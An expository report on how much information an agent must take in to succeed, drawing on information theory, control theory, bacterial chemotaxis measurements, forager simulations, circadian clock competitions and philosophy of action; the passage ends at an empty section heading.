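Suppose that each morning a fair coin decides whether a bird's food is at A or B, and the bird has time to visit only one of them. Call the food's location W. The bird's eyes produce a reading M, the reading leads to a choice of direction Q, and the flight ends at a place R. The bird may misread the scene, choose the wrong direction for its reading, or get blown off course. It succeeds when R matches W. Let ε be the share of mornings on which it fails. The *binary entropy* of ε is the uncertainty about a yes-or-no question whose answer is "yes" with probability ε:

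h(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂ (1 − ε)

The theorem states that if ε is below one half, then I(W;M), I(M;Q) and I(Q;R) must each be at least

1 − h(ε)

A bird that fails one morning in ten therefore needs at least 0.531 bits across every link.

The proof starts with someone who sees only where the bird landed and guesses that the food is there. This guess is wrong with probability ε, so it leaves at most h(ε) bits of uncertainty about the coin toss. Since the toss contains one bit, the landing place must carry at least 1 − h(ε) bits of information about it. The landing place depends on the food only through the chain, and no step in a chain can restore information that an earlier step has lost, so every link must also carry at least 1 − h(ε) bits.

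The result depends on several assumptions:

- The challenge is a fair coin toss, and nothing the system has stored predicts it. If the food were at A on nine mornings in ten, a bird that always flew to A would fail only 10% of the time without looking.
- The two challenges need different responses, so no single response succeeds more than half the time. A tortoise's shell works against an attack from either side, so the tortoise doesn't have to know which side the attack is coming from.
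- The challenge affects the result only through the chain. If the wind that blows the food to A also blows the bird there, the bird doesn't need its eyes.
- The errors at different links are independent, with no hidden common cause. Suppose one hidden coin scrambled the bird's reading and later reversed its flight in exactly the same cases. The bird would always reach the food, although its reading alone carried no information about where the food was.

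LuValle and colleagues stress that the theorem doesn't exclude dormancy or passive protection, and that its starting assumption doesn't hold if the challenge is predictable or the information already exists. The minimum is also an average over background conditions, so a bird that sees well on clear mornings can meet it even if it takes in no information in fog and has to guess.

### The same information with opposite results

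LuValle and colleagues simulated controllers to show that the information isn't enough for success. In each controller, the sensor erred 10% of the time, the internal link erred 5% of the time, and the action failed 10% of the time. A corrective controller responds as its reading indicates, an inverting controller does the opposite, and an open-loop controller ignores the reading and tosses a coin. They tested each controller on 100,000 challenges.

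| Controller | Sensor link (bits) | Internal link (bits) | Action link (bits) | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective | 0.531 | 0.714 | 0.531 | 78.8% |
| Inverting | 0.531 | 0.714 | 0.531 | 21.2% |
| Open-loop | 0.531 | 0 | 0.531 | 50% |

The corrective controller fails 21.2% of the time. For that failure rate, the theorem requires only about 0.255 bits of information per link, and the controller has more than twice that at every link. The inverting controller has the same amount of information at each link but fails more than half the time.

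The two controllers score alike because the score measures how much information a system has, not how well the system responds to it. For the same reason, a memory that always points to the wrong place still carries a full bit. No system can beat chance without the information, but a system that has it also needs a suitable rule for responding.

A controller's rule for responding to its sensor is also a kind of stored information. Suppose a coin toss at the factory decides whether each sensor is wired normally or with its outputs swapped. A controller that always succeeds must then start with 1 bit about its sensor, or learn it by trial and error. So even a system that observes every challenge needs a rule that fits its sensor, and the current observation doesn't show which rule fits.

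### How long stored information lasts

A bird often begins with some information about where its food is. The theorem can be extended to this case by the same reasoning. The extension below is new to this report and is not a result of LuValle and colleagues.

Let S be everything the system has stored. Before the system observes anything, H(W|S) bits of uncertainty about the challenge remain. If it then fails with probability ε, its stored and acquired information together can leave at most h(ε) bits. The observations must account for the difference:

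acquired information ≥ H(W|S) − h(ε)

A bird whose memory is right 90% of the time starts with 0.469 bits of uncertainty. It needs no new information to keep its failure rate at 10%, but to lower that rate to 5% it needs at least 0.469 − 0.286, or about 0.183 bits. Even that much may not be enough. When the bird with one glimpse took a second, it gained 0.211 bits and still chose the right place only 90% of the time.

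Now suppose the system faces a series of T challenges. The *entropy rate* r is the long-run average uncertainty about the next challenge for someone who knows all the earlier ones. If the series is statistically steady, its total uncertainty is at least Tr. The system starts with I₀ bits about the whole series, and an average failure rate of ε leaves at most T × h(ε) bits of uncertainty. Therefore

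acquired information ≥ T(r − h(ε)) − I₀

This assumes that the system's responses don't affect later challenges. An animal that can move its food may make its own surroundings more predictable.

Stored information alone can be enough only while the right-hand side is zero or less, so it can cover at most I₀/(r − h(ε)) challenges. Suppose a bird has 100 bits of information about which side of each tree in a long row has food, and a fair coin flip decided the side for each tree. If the bird may fail 10% of the time, its memory can be enough for at most 100/0.531, or about 188 trees.

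| Failures allowed | Bits needed per challenge | Most challenges on 100 stored bits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 100 |
| 10% | 0.531 | about 188 |
| 25% | 0.189 | about 530 |
| 40% | 0.029 | about 3,440 |
| 50% | 0 | no limit |

Simple ways of storing the information fall well short of these limits. A bird that remembers 100 trees exactly and guesses at 25 more will fail at half of those 25 on average, or 10% of all 125. It can do slightly better by remembering 82 trees exactly and dividing another 54 into groups of three. For each group, it stores one bit for the side that has food at two or more of the trees, then searches that side at all three. The bird is right at 75% of the grouped trees on average, so it covers 136 trees with 100 bits and fails at just under 10% of them. Getting close to 188 trees would take much more elaborate coding over long stretches of trees.

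A larger memory only delays the plan's failure, since doubling the stored bits doubles the limit. If the challenges are predictable enough for r to fall to h(ε), the formula sets no limit, which can be misleading. Suppose each tree independently has a 90% chance of having food on the left. The entropy rate is 0.469 bits, which equals h(0.1), but a bird that always searches on the left will still fail 10% of the time forever.

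In another row, the food is equally likely to be on either side overall, but 90% of the time it is on the same side as at the previous tree. The entropy rate is again 0.469 bits. A bird that sees where the food was at each tree can search the same side of the next one and be right 90% of the time. Without looking, it gradually loses track, and its success falls toward 50% once its memory runs out. The formula gives a minimum of zero for both rows, even though the bird in the second row needs new information.

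### What feedback adds to a fixed plan

Control theorists have studied a related limit, on how far a controller can reduce uncertainty about the thing it controls. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), compare open-loop control, which acts on a plan fixed in advance, with closed-loop control, which acts on observations. They prove that

entropy removed with feedback ≤ most entropy removable without feedback + I(X;C)

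where X is the initial state of the controlled thing and C is the controller's state after observing it. Each bit of observation can thus improve on the open-loop maximum by at most one bit.

Their main example works like the push-button lamp. The lamp is equally likely to be on or off, and the controller can only press the button or leave it alone. If the controller presses without looking, the state of the lamp is as uncertain as before. If it looks first and presses only when the lamp is on, the lamp always ends up off, so one bit of observation has removed one bit of entropy.

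With a separate off switch, the controller wouldn't need to check whether the lamp was on, because the switch leaves it off either way. Touchette and Lloyd point out that such *dissipative* actions, which take different starting states to the same final state, make the information unnecessary. When the switch lowers the lamp's entropy, the entropy of the controller or the surroundings must rise by at least as much. Whether a fixed plan fails therefore depends on what the controller can do as well as on what it can predict.

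Touchette and Lloyd's longer follow-up, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, considers a sensor that makes errors. If the sensor is wrong one time in ten and the lamp is equally likely to be on or off, the controller gains 0.531 bits of information and removes 0.531 bits of uncertainty about the lamp. If the lamp is already off 90% of the time, the same sensor still provides 0.211 bits, but a controller that always follows it removes no uncertainty, because the lamp is on in 10% of cases both before and after it acts.

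The follow-up also makes clear that the open-loop maximum must cover every possible starting distribution, not just the actual one. Suppose a ball is equally likely to be in any of four trays. One lever moves a ball from tray 1 or 2 into tray 1 and leaves a ball in tray 3 or 4 where it is. The other lever moves a ball from tray 3 or 4 into tray 1, and moves a ball from tray 1 to tray 3 or from tray 2 to tray 4. Pulling either lever blindly removes half a bit of entropy. A controller that knows which pair of trays has the ball can always move it to tray 1, removing all 2 bits of entropy. One bit of information therefore lets the controller remove 1.5 bits more than a blind plan could from the same start. The theorem still holds, because either lever can remove a full bit without feedback if the ball is equally likely to start in either of the two trays that the lever merges.

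Touchette and Lloyd's limit applies to a single step. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) calls the version for several steps very weak, because it guarantees only that some strategy obeys the limit. For control that continues indefinitely, *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control* (Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues, 2026) shows that the rate of transfer entropy from the controlled system to the controller's actions must be at least the rate at which the system's entropy would begin to rise if control stopped.

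Suppose the lamp also switches itself on or off at random, once a minute on average. By Leighton and colleagues' formula, keeping it off 70% of the time takes at least 0.49 bits of information per minute. The minimum rises to about 2.5 bits per minute for 90% and about 6.5 for 99%. Even a controller that started with information about future switches would eventually use it up.

The minimum applies to the information the controller itself takes in only if the controller's state alone determines the change it makes, as when pressing a button always flips the lamp. An off switch is again an exception, because a controller that holds it down can keep the lamp off without any information about the lamp. Leighton and colleagues also show that control may need no information when the aim is to spread a system's states more widely than they would spread on their own.

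### Sensing or switching at random

A bird that guesses wrong goes hungry, but a population can survive without new information if some of its members happen to suit the conditions. For example, some *Escherichia coli* cells switch spontaneously into a slow-growing form that antibiotics are less likely to kill. These cells can survive an antibiotic without having detected it.

*Phenotypic Diversity, Population Growth, and Information in Fluctuating Environments* (Kussell and Leibler, 2005) compares this strategy with sensing. In its model, the environment changes at random among several types, and each type favours a different *phenotype*, a form or behaviour that cells with the same genes can adopt. In responsive switching, cells sense each change and adopt the favoured phenotype, but maintaining the sensor slows their growth at all times. In random switching, cells change phenotype at fixed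 rates whatever the environment, so some cells always have the wrong phenotype, but others are ready for the next change.

When cells switch phenotypes at random, the population grows fastest if they switch from phenotype j to phenotype i at a rate equal to the probability that environment i follows environment j, divided by the average duration of environment j. Even at these rates, the population grows more slowly when the order of environments is harder to predict.

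Kussell and Leibler work out how much a sensor can cost and still be worth having. If all environments last equally long on average and all the wrong phenotypes grow equally slowly, sensing wins when its cost c, measured as a reduction in growth rate, satisfies

c < (1/τ) [1 + ln(Δτ/2) − ln(1 + Δ/H) + I_env]

Here τ is the average duration of an environment, Δ is the growth advantage of the right phenotype, H is the rate at which sensing cells switch, and I_env is the entropy of the changes, measured in natural-logarithm units. The formula assumes that environments last long enough for the population to settle.

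For example, suppose Δ is 1 per hour, sensing cells switch almost instantly, and two environments alternate. If each environment lasts 20 hours on average, a sensor is worth having when it lowers the growth rate by less than about 0.165 per hour. If each lasts 200 hours, this limit drops to about 0.028. With five environments lasting 20 hours each, and the other four equally likely to come next, the limit rises to about 0.234. Sensing is therefore worth more when changes are frequent and hard to predict, while rare changes favour random switching.

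Random switchers store information about how the environment usually changes, and Kussell and Leibler attribute this information to natural selection. The cells don't detect which environment they are in. But after a change, the cells that suit the new environment outgrow the others, so the population's make-up comes to match it. An investigator would therefore find information entering the population, but might find none entering a single cell if that were treated as the system.

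In a simpler model, a fair coin sets the environment in each generation, and only cells with the matching phenotype reproduce, leaving k offspring each. A population split evenly between the two phenotypes multiplies by k/2 every generation, so it grows without sensing any cue if k is above 2. This doesn't conflict with LuValle and colleagues' theorem, because the even split is a single response that works in both environments.

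If k is 1.8, the population shrinks by 10% per generation and needs information to survive. *Cell behavior in the face of uncertainty* (2023) explains that in simple cases like this, a cue shared by all the cells raises the growth rate by the mutual information between cue and environment. A cue that is right 90% of the time adds 0.531 doublings per generation, as long as 10% of the cells bet against it. The population then grows by about 30% per generation. To stop shrinking, it needs at least 1 − log₂ 1.8, or about 0.152, bits per generation. *The Value of Information for Populations in Varying Environments* (2010) compares such limits with the "law of requisite variety", an early result in cybernetics under which the value of information for control can't exceed the mutual information between a disturbance and its measurement.

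The equality fails if each cell reads the environment separately. If the cells' errors are independent and accuracy is still 90%, about 90% of the cells read the environment correctly in every generation. The gain is then 0.848 doublings, although each reading still carries only 0.531 bits. Sensing also helps only if what the cells sense is related to the environment they will face. *Phenotypic diversity and population growth in fluctuating environment* (2009) proves that if successive environments are independent, sensing the present one gives no advantage to cells preparing for the next.

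### If agency includes success

These results are about success at particular tasks, so they apply to agency only if being an agent includes succeeding at such tasks. If it does, and the tasks meet the theorem's conditions, an agent must take in information while performing them, because no memory predicts the challenge and no single response works. The results don't support the same requirement at other times.

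Someone who holds that agency means acting for one's own ends can reject the first step. When a bird's memory runs out at the 189th tree and it searches the wrong side, it fails to find food but is still acting to find it. If every failure ended agency, even the corrective controller would stop being an agent about one time in five. A defender of the requirement would probably ask only for better-than-chance success over many attempts. The inverting controller would then not be an agent, despite all the information passing through it, so the requirement would have to include the right rule as well as the information.

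The strongest case for making success part of agency comes from self-maintenance, since an organism that fails too often dies. But the success rate it needs depends on its circumstances. A bird that can survive by finding food on half its mornings can guess every time, and the theorem then requires no information. If it needs to find food on 90% of mornings, it must take in at least 0.531 bits each morning.

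## What happens when organisms and model agents lose information

How often an animal must find food depends on how much fuel it can carry, how fast it burns that fuel and how much food there is. Sowinski and colleagues simulated a forager for which all three are known. They then degraded its only sense step by step to see how much information it could lose before its life shortened.

### A forager with a failing sensor

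The forager moves at constant speed across a flat square. It burns fuel at a constant rate and dies when the fuel runs out. Pieces of food appear at random places and decay after a while. The forager collects any piece within 1 unit of it and can detect food up to 4 units away. When it detects food and has no target, it turns toward the nearest piece and moves in a straight line until it collects something.

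In the main simulations, the square is 100 units wide and starts with 1,000 pieces of food, each worth a tenth of a full tank. The forager starts in the middle with half a tank and can travel 20 units on a full one. Sowinski and colleagues ran 10,000 foragers at each of 200 levels of noise and measured viability by average lifetime.

The noise affects only the direction in which the forager sets off when it detects food. At noise level η, its heading is wrong by a random angle of up to η × 180° on either side. Each detection then transfers

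T = log₂(1/η)

bits about the direction of the food. Halving the range of possible errors adds one bit. A perfect sensor would transfer infinitely many bits, because it would take infinite precision to specify a direction exactly, so most of what such a sensor supplies can't matter to the forager.

Simple geometry shows how much does. A forager that sets off at an angle θ from food at distance R passes within R sin θ of it, and still collects the food if this is no more than the collection radius r. The critical noise level η_c therefore satisfies

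sin(πη_c) = r/R

With r = 1 and R = 4, the largest safe error is about 14.5° and η_c is about 0.080, which corresponds to about 3.6 bits per detection. The same geometry gives the forager's chance of hitting food it detects at the edge of its range.

| Largest error in heading | Bits per detection | Chance of hitting food 4 units away |
|---|---|---|
| 11.25° | 4 | 100% |
| 14.5° | 3.6 | 100% |
| 22.5° | 3 | 64% |
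| 45° | 2 | 32% |
| 90° | 1 | 16% |
| 180° | 0 | 8% |

Above the threshold of 3.6 bits, extra precision shortens the forager's path only a little. Sowinski and colleagues derive a lower bound implying that a forager exactly at the threshold should live at least about 96% as long as one with a perfect sensor. Below the threshold, each lost bit halves the chance of reaching distant food, and the average lifetime falls steeply. A forager just below the threshold doesn't starve at once, because it can still reach nearer food with larger errors.

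Above the threshold, the simulations lasted about 750 time steps on average, or 15 times as long as a full tank lasts. According to a formula that agrees well with the simulations, a forager with no information about direction survives at this speed for only about 0.83 times as long as a full tank lasts. It starts with half a tank and gets the rest from food it finds by chance.

The threshold stayed the same when Sowinski and colleagues changed the forager's speed or let it wander at random when it had no target. But how much a forager loses by falling below the threshold depends on how easily it finds food by chance. A forager with no sense of direction would live as long as 5 full tanks last if each tank carried it 45 units instead of 20. At 50 units, it would find food often enough to live indefinitely.

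The foragers start with no map, so the model tests whether they need acquired information, which Kolchinsky and Wolpert call *observed semantic information*. It supports the idea that a forager must exchange information with its environment during its lifetime, but not at every moment, because the forager takes one reading and then holds its course without checking. This also helps explain why the threshold isn't lower, since a forager that corrected its heading on the way could manage with less precise readings.

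Even when noise removes all sense of direction, the forager can still detect that food is in range. Losing information shortens its life, but it moves and feeds by the same rules until it dies. The lifetime curve can't establish whether the forager was ever an agent, because that depends on how agency is defined.

### How little a bacterium needs to know

Real cells are harder to study because nobody can remove their information one bit at a time. In *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021) instead estimated how much information the bacterium takes in while climbing a gradient, then compared its speed with the maximum speed that much information allows.

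Mattingly and colleagues couldn't measure the information a cell uses to climb a gradient by taking the mutual information between what it senses and what it does. In a gradient that doesn't change, the concentration around the cell rises or falls only because the cell is moving, so sensing and behaviour are related even in a cell that ignores its receptors. They therefore divided this information into two transfer entropy rates, one from behaviour to signal and one from signal to behaviour. Only the second has to be above zero for the cell to climb.

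For a model cell that runs and tumbles in a shallow gradient, they derived an upper limit on its average speed up the gradient, v_d, as a fraction of its swimming speed, v₀:

v_d / v₀ ≤ F √( ln 2 × İ / 12D )

Here İ is the information rate from signal to behaviour in bits per second, D is the rate at which random jostling turns the cell, and F depends on how the cell runs and tumbles. For a typical cell, F is about 0.53. A cell would need about 1 bit per second to know before every tumble whether conditions were improving. The formula implies that one hundredth of that is enough to climb at about 6% of swimming speed. At that rate, the cell does barely better than chance at each decision, but its runs are slightly longer in the right direction, so over many runs it moves that way.

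To find out how much information real cells get, Mattingly and colleagues combined several experiments. They tracked swimming cells to learn what changes in concentration a cell normally meets. They also fixed cells to glass and used fluorescent labels to follow an enzyme that carries the signal from the receptors toward the motors. In 442 cells they measured how the enzyme responded to small steps in concentration, and in 262 they measured its random fluctuations when the concentration stayed the same. From these figures they calculated an information rate of

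0.22 g² bits per second

where g is the steepness of the gradient per millimetre. In separate experiments they measured how fast cells climbed gradients with g between 0.1 and 0.4.

| | Shallowest gradient (g = 0.1) | Steepest gradient (g = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Information rate, calculated from measurements | 0.0022 bits per second | 0.035 bits per second |
| Time to gain one bit | about 7.6 minutes | about 28 seconds |
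| Climbing speed, from the line fitted to measurements | 0.43 μm per second | 1.7 μm per second |
| Share of swimming speed | 1.9% | 7.6% |

The cells climbed at about 66% of the theoretical maximum speed for the information they had. The climbing speeds come from real cells in real gradients, but the maximum was calculated for the model cell. The information rate is partly measured and partly theoretical, because it combines measurements on different cells using a theory of weak signals.

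The formula has no threshold like the forager's. Speed rises with the square root of information, so if a cell uses its remaining information equally well, any partial loss slows it, but by a smaller proportion than the information lost. Such a cell keeps about 71% of its speed after losing half its information, and 10% after losing 99%.

Stored information couldn't replace this trickle of new information for long. Even if a cell began with a perfect record of which way was up the gradient, tumbles and random jostling would soon turn it another way. In the tracking data, the correlation between a cell's present and earlier velocity along the gradient fell to about a third in 1.2 seconds. This is a natural example of the theoretical limit on how long stored information can be enough.

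In a follow-up, *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2025) compared the information in the enzyme's activity with the information in the arrival of molecules at the receptors, which sets a physical limit for any sensor. In shallow gradients, the cells retained little more than 1% of the arrival information at best. In the steepest gradient considered, the figure rose to about 10%, but mainly because the physical limit levelled off. The researchers attribute the loss to noise inside the cell.

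In *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?*, Endres (2026) replies that cells may not need the information they lose. He cites earlier work in which a model fitted to experimental data gave climbing speeds that varied by only a few percent across a wide range of noise levels. *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits* (2026) also describes a regime in which climbing speed doesn't depend on input noise. These results may be compatible with the follow-up. If noise inside the cell is already much larger than the noise in arriving molecules, making the arrivals noisier will hardly change how much information the cell gets. An ideal cell without the internal noise could still do better, and Endres notes that it climbed a few times faster in the follow-up's simulations. He also points out that this work relies mainly on information theory, not on independent simulations of the cell's mechanism.

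These measurements support the need for current exchange in one task, because the cell doesn't climb the gradient without a flow of information from signal to behaviour. Even in the steepest gradient, the cell needs almost half a minute to gain a single bit, and it makes many decisions about whether to tumble in that time, so "current" has to cover a period at least that long. A cell in a uniform liquid has no gradient to learn about, but it keeps the capacity for exchange because it could respond if one appeared.

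### The loop between behaviour and signal

The 2021 study focused on the flow of information from signal to behaviour. But when a bacterium tumbles, it also changes what it will sense next. In *A behavior-environment information loop drives sensory navigation*, Chen, Leighton and colleagues (2026) measured the flow in both directions, calling signal to behaviour *reactive* and behaviour to signal *active*.

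They began with a model that has only four states: the navigator is either running or tumbling, and is facing either up or down the gradient. It is more likely to stop running when it faces down. For weak control in a noisy environment, Chen and colleagues showed that performance depends on the two flows roughly as

A √reactive + B √(reactive × active) − C × reactive

where A, B and C are positive numbers set by the model's other rates. Every term contains the reactive flow, so without it there is no navigation. The active flow appears only in the middle term, so navigation can continue without it. In that case the navigator can't influence which way it faces, because it turns around just as often when running as when tumbling. But it still spends more time running when it happens to face uphill.

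The full formula accounted for about 95% of the variation in performance across many settings of the model, while the square root of the reactive flow alone accounted for about 40%. Chen and colleagues then applied the formula to recorded tracks of three organisms, covering more than 5,000 hours for *E. coli*, 600 for the worm *C. elegans* and 13 for walking fruit flies. They reduced each track to two kinds of behaviour and two kinds of signal, and pooled tracks into groups because single tracks contained too few changes. The next table shows how much prediction error fell when the formula included the term combining both flows, compared with using the square root of the reactive flow alone.

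| Navigator | Source of data | Groups | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-state model | simulated | 16,000 | 75.1% |
| Detailed model of a bacterium | simulated | 200 | 52.9% |
| Program trained by rewards | simulated | 461 | 17.8% |
| *E. coli* | measured | 70 | 12.1% |
| *C. elegans* | measured | 121 | 10.5% |
| Fruit fly | measured | 104 | 8.7% |

The combined term helps in every case, and a statistical comparison that penalises extra terms also favours it. But the improvement is much smaller in living organisms than in the model that inspired the formula. For *E. coli*, the estimated flows were around 0.01 bits per second. This is the same order of magnitude as the earlier estimate from the signalling pathway, although the two methods have little in common.

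Organisms can also do about equally well with different mixtures of the flows. One group of bacteria climbed at 0.40 μm per second with a mostly active flow, and another climbed at 0.45 μm per second with a mostly reactive one. In fruit flies following a patchy odour plume, the reactive flow was strongest far downwind, where encounters with the odour were hard to predict, while the active flow was strongest near the plume's edges upwind, where the flies repeatedly left the odour and came back.

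When the four-state model keeps its direction well during runs, it performs best with an intermediate amount of active flow. Das and ten Wolde's *Navigation driven by bidirectional information transmission between sensing and actuation* (2026), a theoretical study, concludes that the two flows together fully determine performance in shallow gradients.

Chen and colleagues observed the animals without scrambling what they sensed, so the recorded tracks don't show what would happen if an animal lost either flow. They show only that both flows accompany success in normal navigation. The stronger claim that navigation is impossible without reactive flow comes from the model. The model supports the view that an agent needs current information to find its way through unknown surroundings, and it also bears on Abel and colleagues' proposal that an agent must have both plasticity and empowerment.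 The four-state navigator can climb even when its behaviour has no effect on what it senses, so success at this task doesn't require information to flow in both directions.

### Clocks that light can correct

Daily rhythms allow the opposite experiment, in which an organism keeps its contact with the environment but loses stored information. Many organisms have a *circadian clock*, a chemical cycle inside the cell that repeats about once a day. *Computational modelling unravels the precise clockwork of cyanobacteria* lists three defining properties: the clock keeps running without an outside rhythm, it keeps roughly the same period at different temperatures, and it can adjust its timing to cycles of light and darkness. It resembles the free-running clock discussed earlier, except that light and darkness can reset it.

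Resetting matters because the stored period rarely matches the day exactly. Without correction, an organism whose clock has a 22-hour period would be half a cycle off after five and a half 24-hour days. With a 30-hour period, it would be half a cycle off after two and a half.

Biologists have tested the value of such clocks in cyanobacteria, single-celled organisms that live by photosynthesis. *Evaluating the Adaptive Fitness of Circadian Clocks and their Evolution* describes experiments with mutants whose clocks had periods of about 22 and 30 hours. Grown separately, the strains did about equally well, both in constant light and in cycles of light and darkness. The biologists then mixed strains, diluted the cultures from time to time so that growth could continue, and watched which strain took over. *The Circadian Clock Improves Fitness in the Fruit Fly, Drosophila melanogaster* reports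 that in one set of competitions lasting about 50 generations, mutants with a fast clock, a slow clock or no clock all lost to the normal strain under a 24-hour day.

Woelfle and colleagues (2004) found that strains with a working clock outcompeted strains without one in cycles of light and darkness, but not in constant light. This surprised many specialists, who had expected a clock to help in any conditions by keeping a cell's internal processes in order. *Spectres of Clock Evolution* reviews these and related competitions.

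The cells without a clock could still respond to light at dawn, but they couldn't prepare for it. Their defeat shows that acquired information can fail to make up for the loss of stored information, even when the signal is easy to detect. The disadvantage appeared only in competition, so the stored timing would have had almost no value under a viability measure based on how well each strain grew on its own, but a great deal under one that counted competitors as part of the environment.

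In constant light there is no time of day for the clock to match, so it contains no useful information about the surroundings, and its effects may even be harmful. *Mutations in the circadian cycle drive adaptive plasticity in cyanobacteria* reports that when cyanobacteria grew under continuous light for 1,200 generations, mutations in the control of the clock produced a far fitter strain. This fits the idea that a daily programme is a burden in constant light, although the mutations changed how the clock controls the cell and did not remove the clock.

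The competitions don't show whether stored timing is enough on its own. In rhythmic conditions light could correct the clock, and in constant conditions there was no daily cycle for it to match. A direct test would use cells whose clocks ran normally but ignored light, and start them in step with a daily cycle. Even that test would be complicated because light is also the cells' source of energy, so removing the signal with darkness would starve them. The evidence so far bears on the capacity for exchange, since a normal clock can run for days on stored timing but belongs to a cell that can still take in a correction.

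### Moving without feeling the limb

Some studies of people and monkeys come closer to removing ongoing interaction during a single action. In 1982, Rothwell, Traub and colleagues described a man who had lost feeling in his hands to a peripheral nerve disease but had kept almost all his strength. With his eyes closed, he could move his fingers one at a time and draw figures in the air. He could also move his thumb accurately over several distances and at several speeds.

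His hands were nevertheless of little use in daily life. He couldn't write with a pen, fasten his shirt buttons or hold a cup in one hand. Without watching, he couldn't keep up a steady muscle force for more than a second or two, or carry out a long sequence of simple movements. He could make a short movement using stored commands, but small errors built up in longer ones, and with no feeling in his hands, he couldn't detect them.

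Polit and Bizzi found a similar division in experiments on a few monkeys, published in 1978 and 1979. The monkeys learned to point the forearm at a light without seeing the arm. After surgery cut the sensory nerves from the arm, they could still do this, even when the apparatus pushed the arm out of place just before the movement. But when the experimenters changed the arm's position relative to the body, these monkeys missed the target, while monkeys with intact sensory nerves adjusted.

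Polit and Bizzi proposed that a monkey could correct for a push it hadn't felt because the command to its arm sets a balance between opposing muscles. On this account, the muscles pull like springs, so the arm settles at the same angle wherever it starts, and the command needs no information about the starting position. If the monkey's posture changes, however, the old balance points the hand at the wrong place.

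These cases count against the current exchange reading if it requires feedback from the movement itself. It is hard to deny that someone who draws a figure in the air with closed eyes and numb hands is acting. The cases are weaker evidence about the other readings. The man could open his eyes and the monkeys could see the light, so they all had the capacity to take in information. Past exchange had also shaped what they could still do, since the man had normal feeling in his hands before his illness and the monkeys learned to point before their surgery.

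## Whether action requires ongoing guidance

The man who drew figures in the air with numb hands and closed eyes could act without feeling his own movements. But he still had to eat and breathe, and his body had to keep repairing itself. Some theorists attribute an agent's need for interaction to this constant work of staying alive.

### Agents that maintain themselves

In *Agency in Natural and Artificial Systems*, Moreno and Etxeberria (2005) argue that in the simplest organisms, self-construction and activity in the environment are two aspects of one organisation. A cell senses and moves through the same kinds of material change that it uses for internal processes, such as converting energy. The two aspects began to separate in groups of organisms that grew larger and depended on movement to adapt. These organisms developed a specialised system for sensing and moving, which works separately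 from metabolism but depends on metabolism to build and maintain it.

An organism of this kind can't stop interacting with its surroundings for long, because it needs matter and energy from them. But it could receive both without learning anything. The animal fixed to a rock, for example, gets every meal from the sea without registering anything.

Barandiaran and colleagues set three conditions for agency. *Individuality* means the system distinguishes itself from its surroundings through its own activity. *Normativity* means its interactions can go well or badly by its own standard. *Interactional asymmetry* means the system, and not only the environment, is a source of their interaction.

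They consider two ways of measuring this asymmetry and reject both. One is to ask which side supplies the energy, but a gliding bird gets most of its energy from the wind and steers with tiny movements. The other is to look for statistical influence, but a person who dives off a cliff and a person who falls off it interact with the world in almost the same way, except for a split second at the start. Barandiaran and colleagues propose instead that an agent changes the conditions under which it interacts. Let S be the state of the agent, E the state of the environment and p the conditions that the agent can change:

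dS/dt = F(S, E)

dE/dt = G(S, E)

Δp = H(S)

F and G also depend on a wider set of conditions that includes p. The first two equations treat the agent and the environment alike. The third creates the asymmetry between them and holds only for a limited interval. When the diver jumps, muscle movements change S, and this change replaces contact with solid ground with free fall. Gravity then causes most of the remaining motion.

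The environment doesn't appear in the third equation. The agent's state may contain information from outside, because E affects S through the first equation, but asymmetry doesn't require this. It requires that a system alter its coupling with the environment. A shellfish that senses nothing and opens and closes on an internal rhythm would meet this condition, because it regularly changes its contact with the water.

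Normativity involves sensing. Barandiaran and colleagues write that an agent must compensate for deviations from a norm that it generates itself, and they quote Di Paolo's earlier description of an action as beginning with "the sensing of a negative tendency". A system can't compensate for a deviation that it hasn't registered in some way. The deviation may be internal, such as a fall in the system's energy reserves, but it will usually reflect something about the surroundings too.

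Under their more lenient formal definition, a change in the coupling is adaptive if it helps maintain some of the processes that make up the system. If the shellfish's rhythm happens to match the tides, it meets this definition, because opening and closing keeps it alive. It would still fail the stricter requirement of compensation, because it doesn't correct anything. We are unlikely to find such an animal, but Moreno, in *On Minimal Autonomous Agency*, distinguishes the simplest agent we know from the simplest that could exist, and the shellfish is a candidate for the second.

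Mark Bickhard argues that a system represents its surroundings by anticipating how its interactions with them would turn out. A bird that expects to find food if it searches beside a stump is wrong if nothing is there, and it can discover the error by searching. A mere correlation between a system's states and its surroundings doesn't let the system discover errors this way. This is a good reason to think that an agent with representations must be able to interact, but a weaker reason to think that it must be interacting now, since a bird can hold an expectation that it never checks.

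### Intentions that cause the wrong movement

Philosophers of action ask what separates an action from a movement that merely happens to someone. Davidson's influential answer was that the difference lies in the cause. On his view, a person flips a switch intentionally only if the movement results from a suitable desire, such as wanting light, and a belief that flipping the switch will satisfy it. If such a cause were sufficient as well as necessary, a movement could be an action even if the person received no information after it began.

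Davidson saw why the right kind of cause isn't enough. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands shake and the rope slips. His desire and belief have caused his grip to loosen, but he hasn't let go intentionally. In a second example, a gunman tries to kill someone and misses, but the shot wakes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. Philosophers call these *deviant causal chains*, because the desired result comes about in the wrong way.

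One reply is to put more detail into the intention. The gunman planned to kill with a bullet, so events didn't follow his plan. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, objects that this changes the example instead of explaining it, and that a new accident can defeat each added detail. If the plan was to hit the victim in the chest, the bullet might strike a protective vest there and knock the victim onto a knife. To show that even a perfectly detailed plan isn't enough, Di Nucci imagines that Ian shoots at Jen and the bullet follows the planned path exactly, but only because an invisible superhero grabs it halfway and steers it. He concludes that Ian hasn't killed her, because Ian didn't control the shot.

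In *Natural Agency* (1989), John Bishop tried to keep the causal theory by adding control to it. He proposed that the intention must both start the movement and sustain it, through feedback that lets the agent adjust the movement as it happens. This rules out the climber's case, because his intention did nothing to regulate his shaking hands. It also rules out the superhero's steering, because the corrections come from someone other than the agent.

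The climber's case doesn't quite show that action requires an ongoing exchange of information, although Bishop's answer seems to favour that view. The climber can see the rope slipping and feel it run through his fingers, so he has ample feedback, but his hands don't respond to it. He lacks a connection from what he knows and intends to what his hands do. An account of action has to supply that connection, and feedback is one way to do so.

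### Ready to step in

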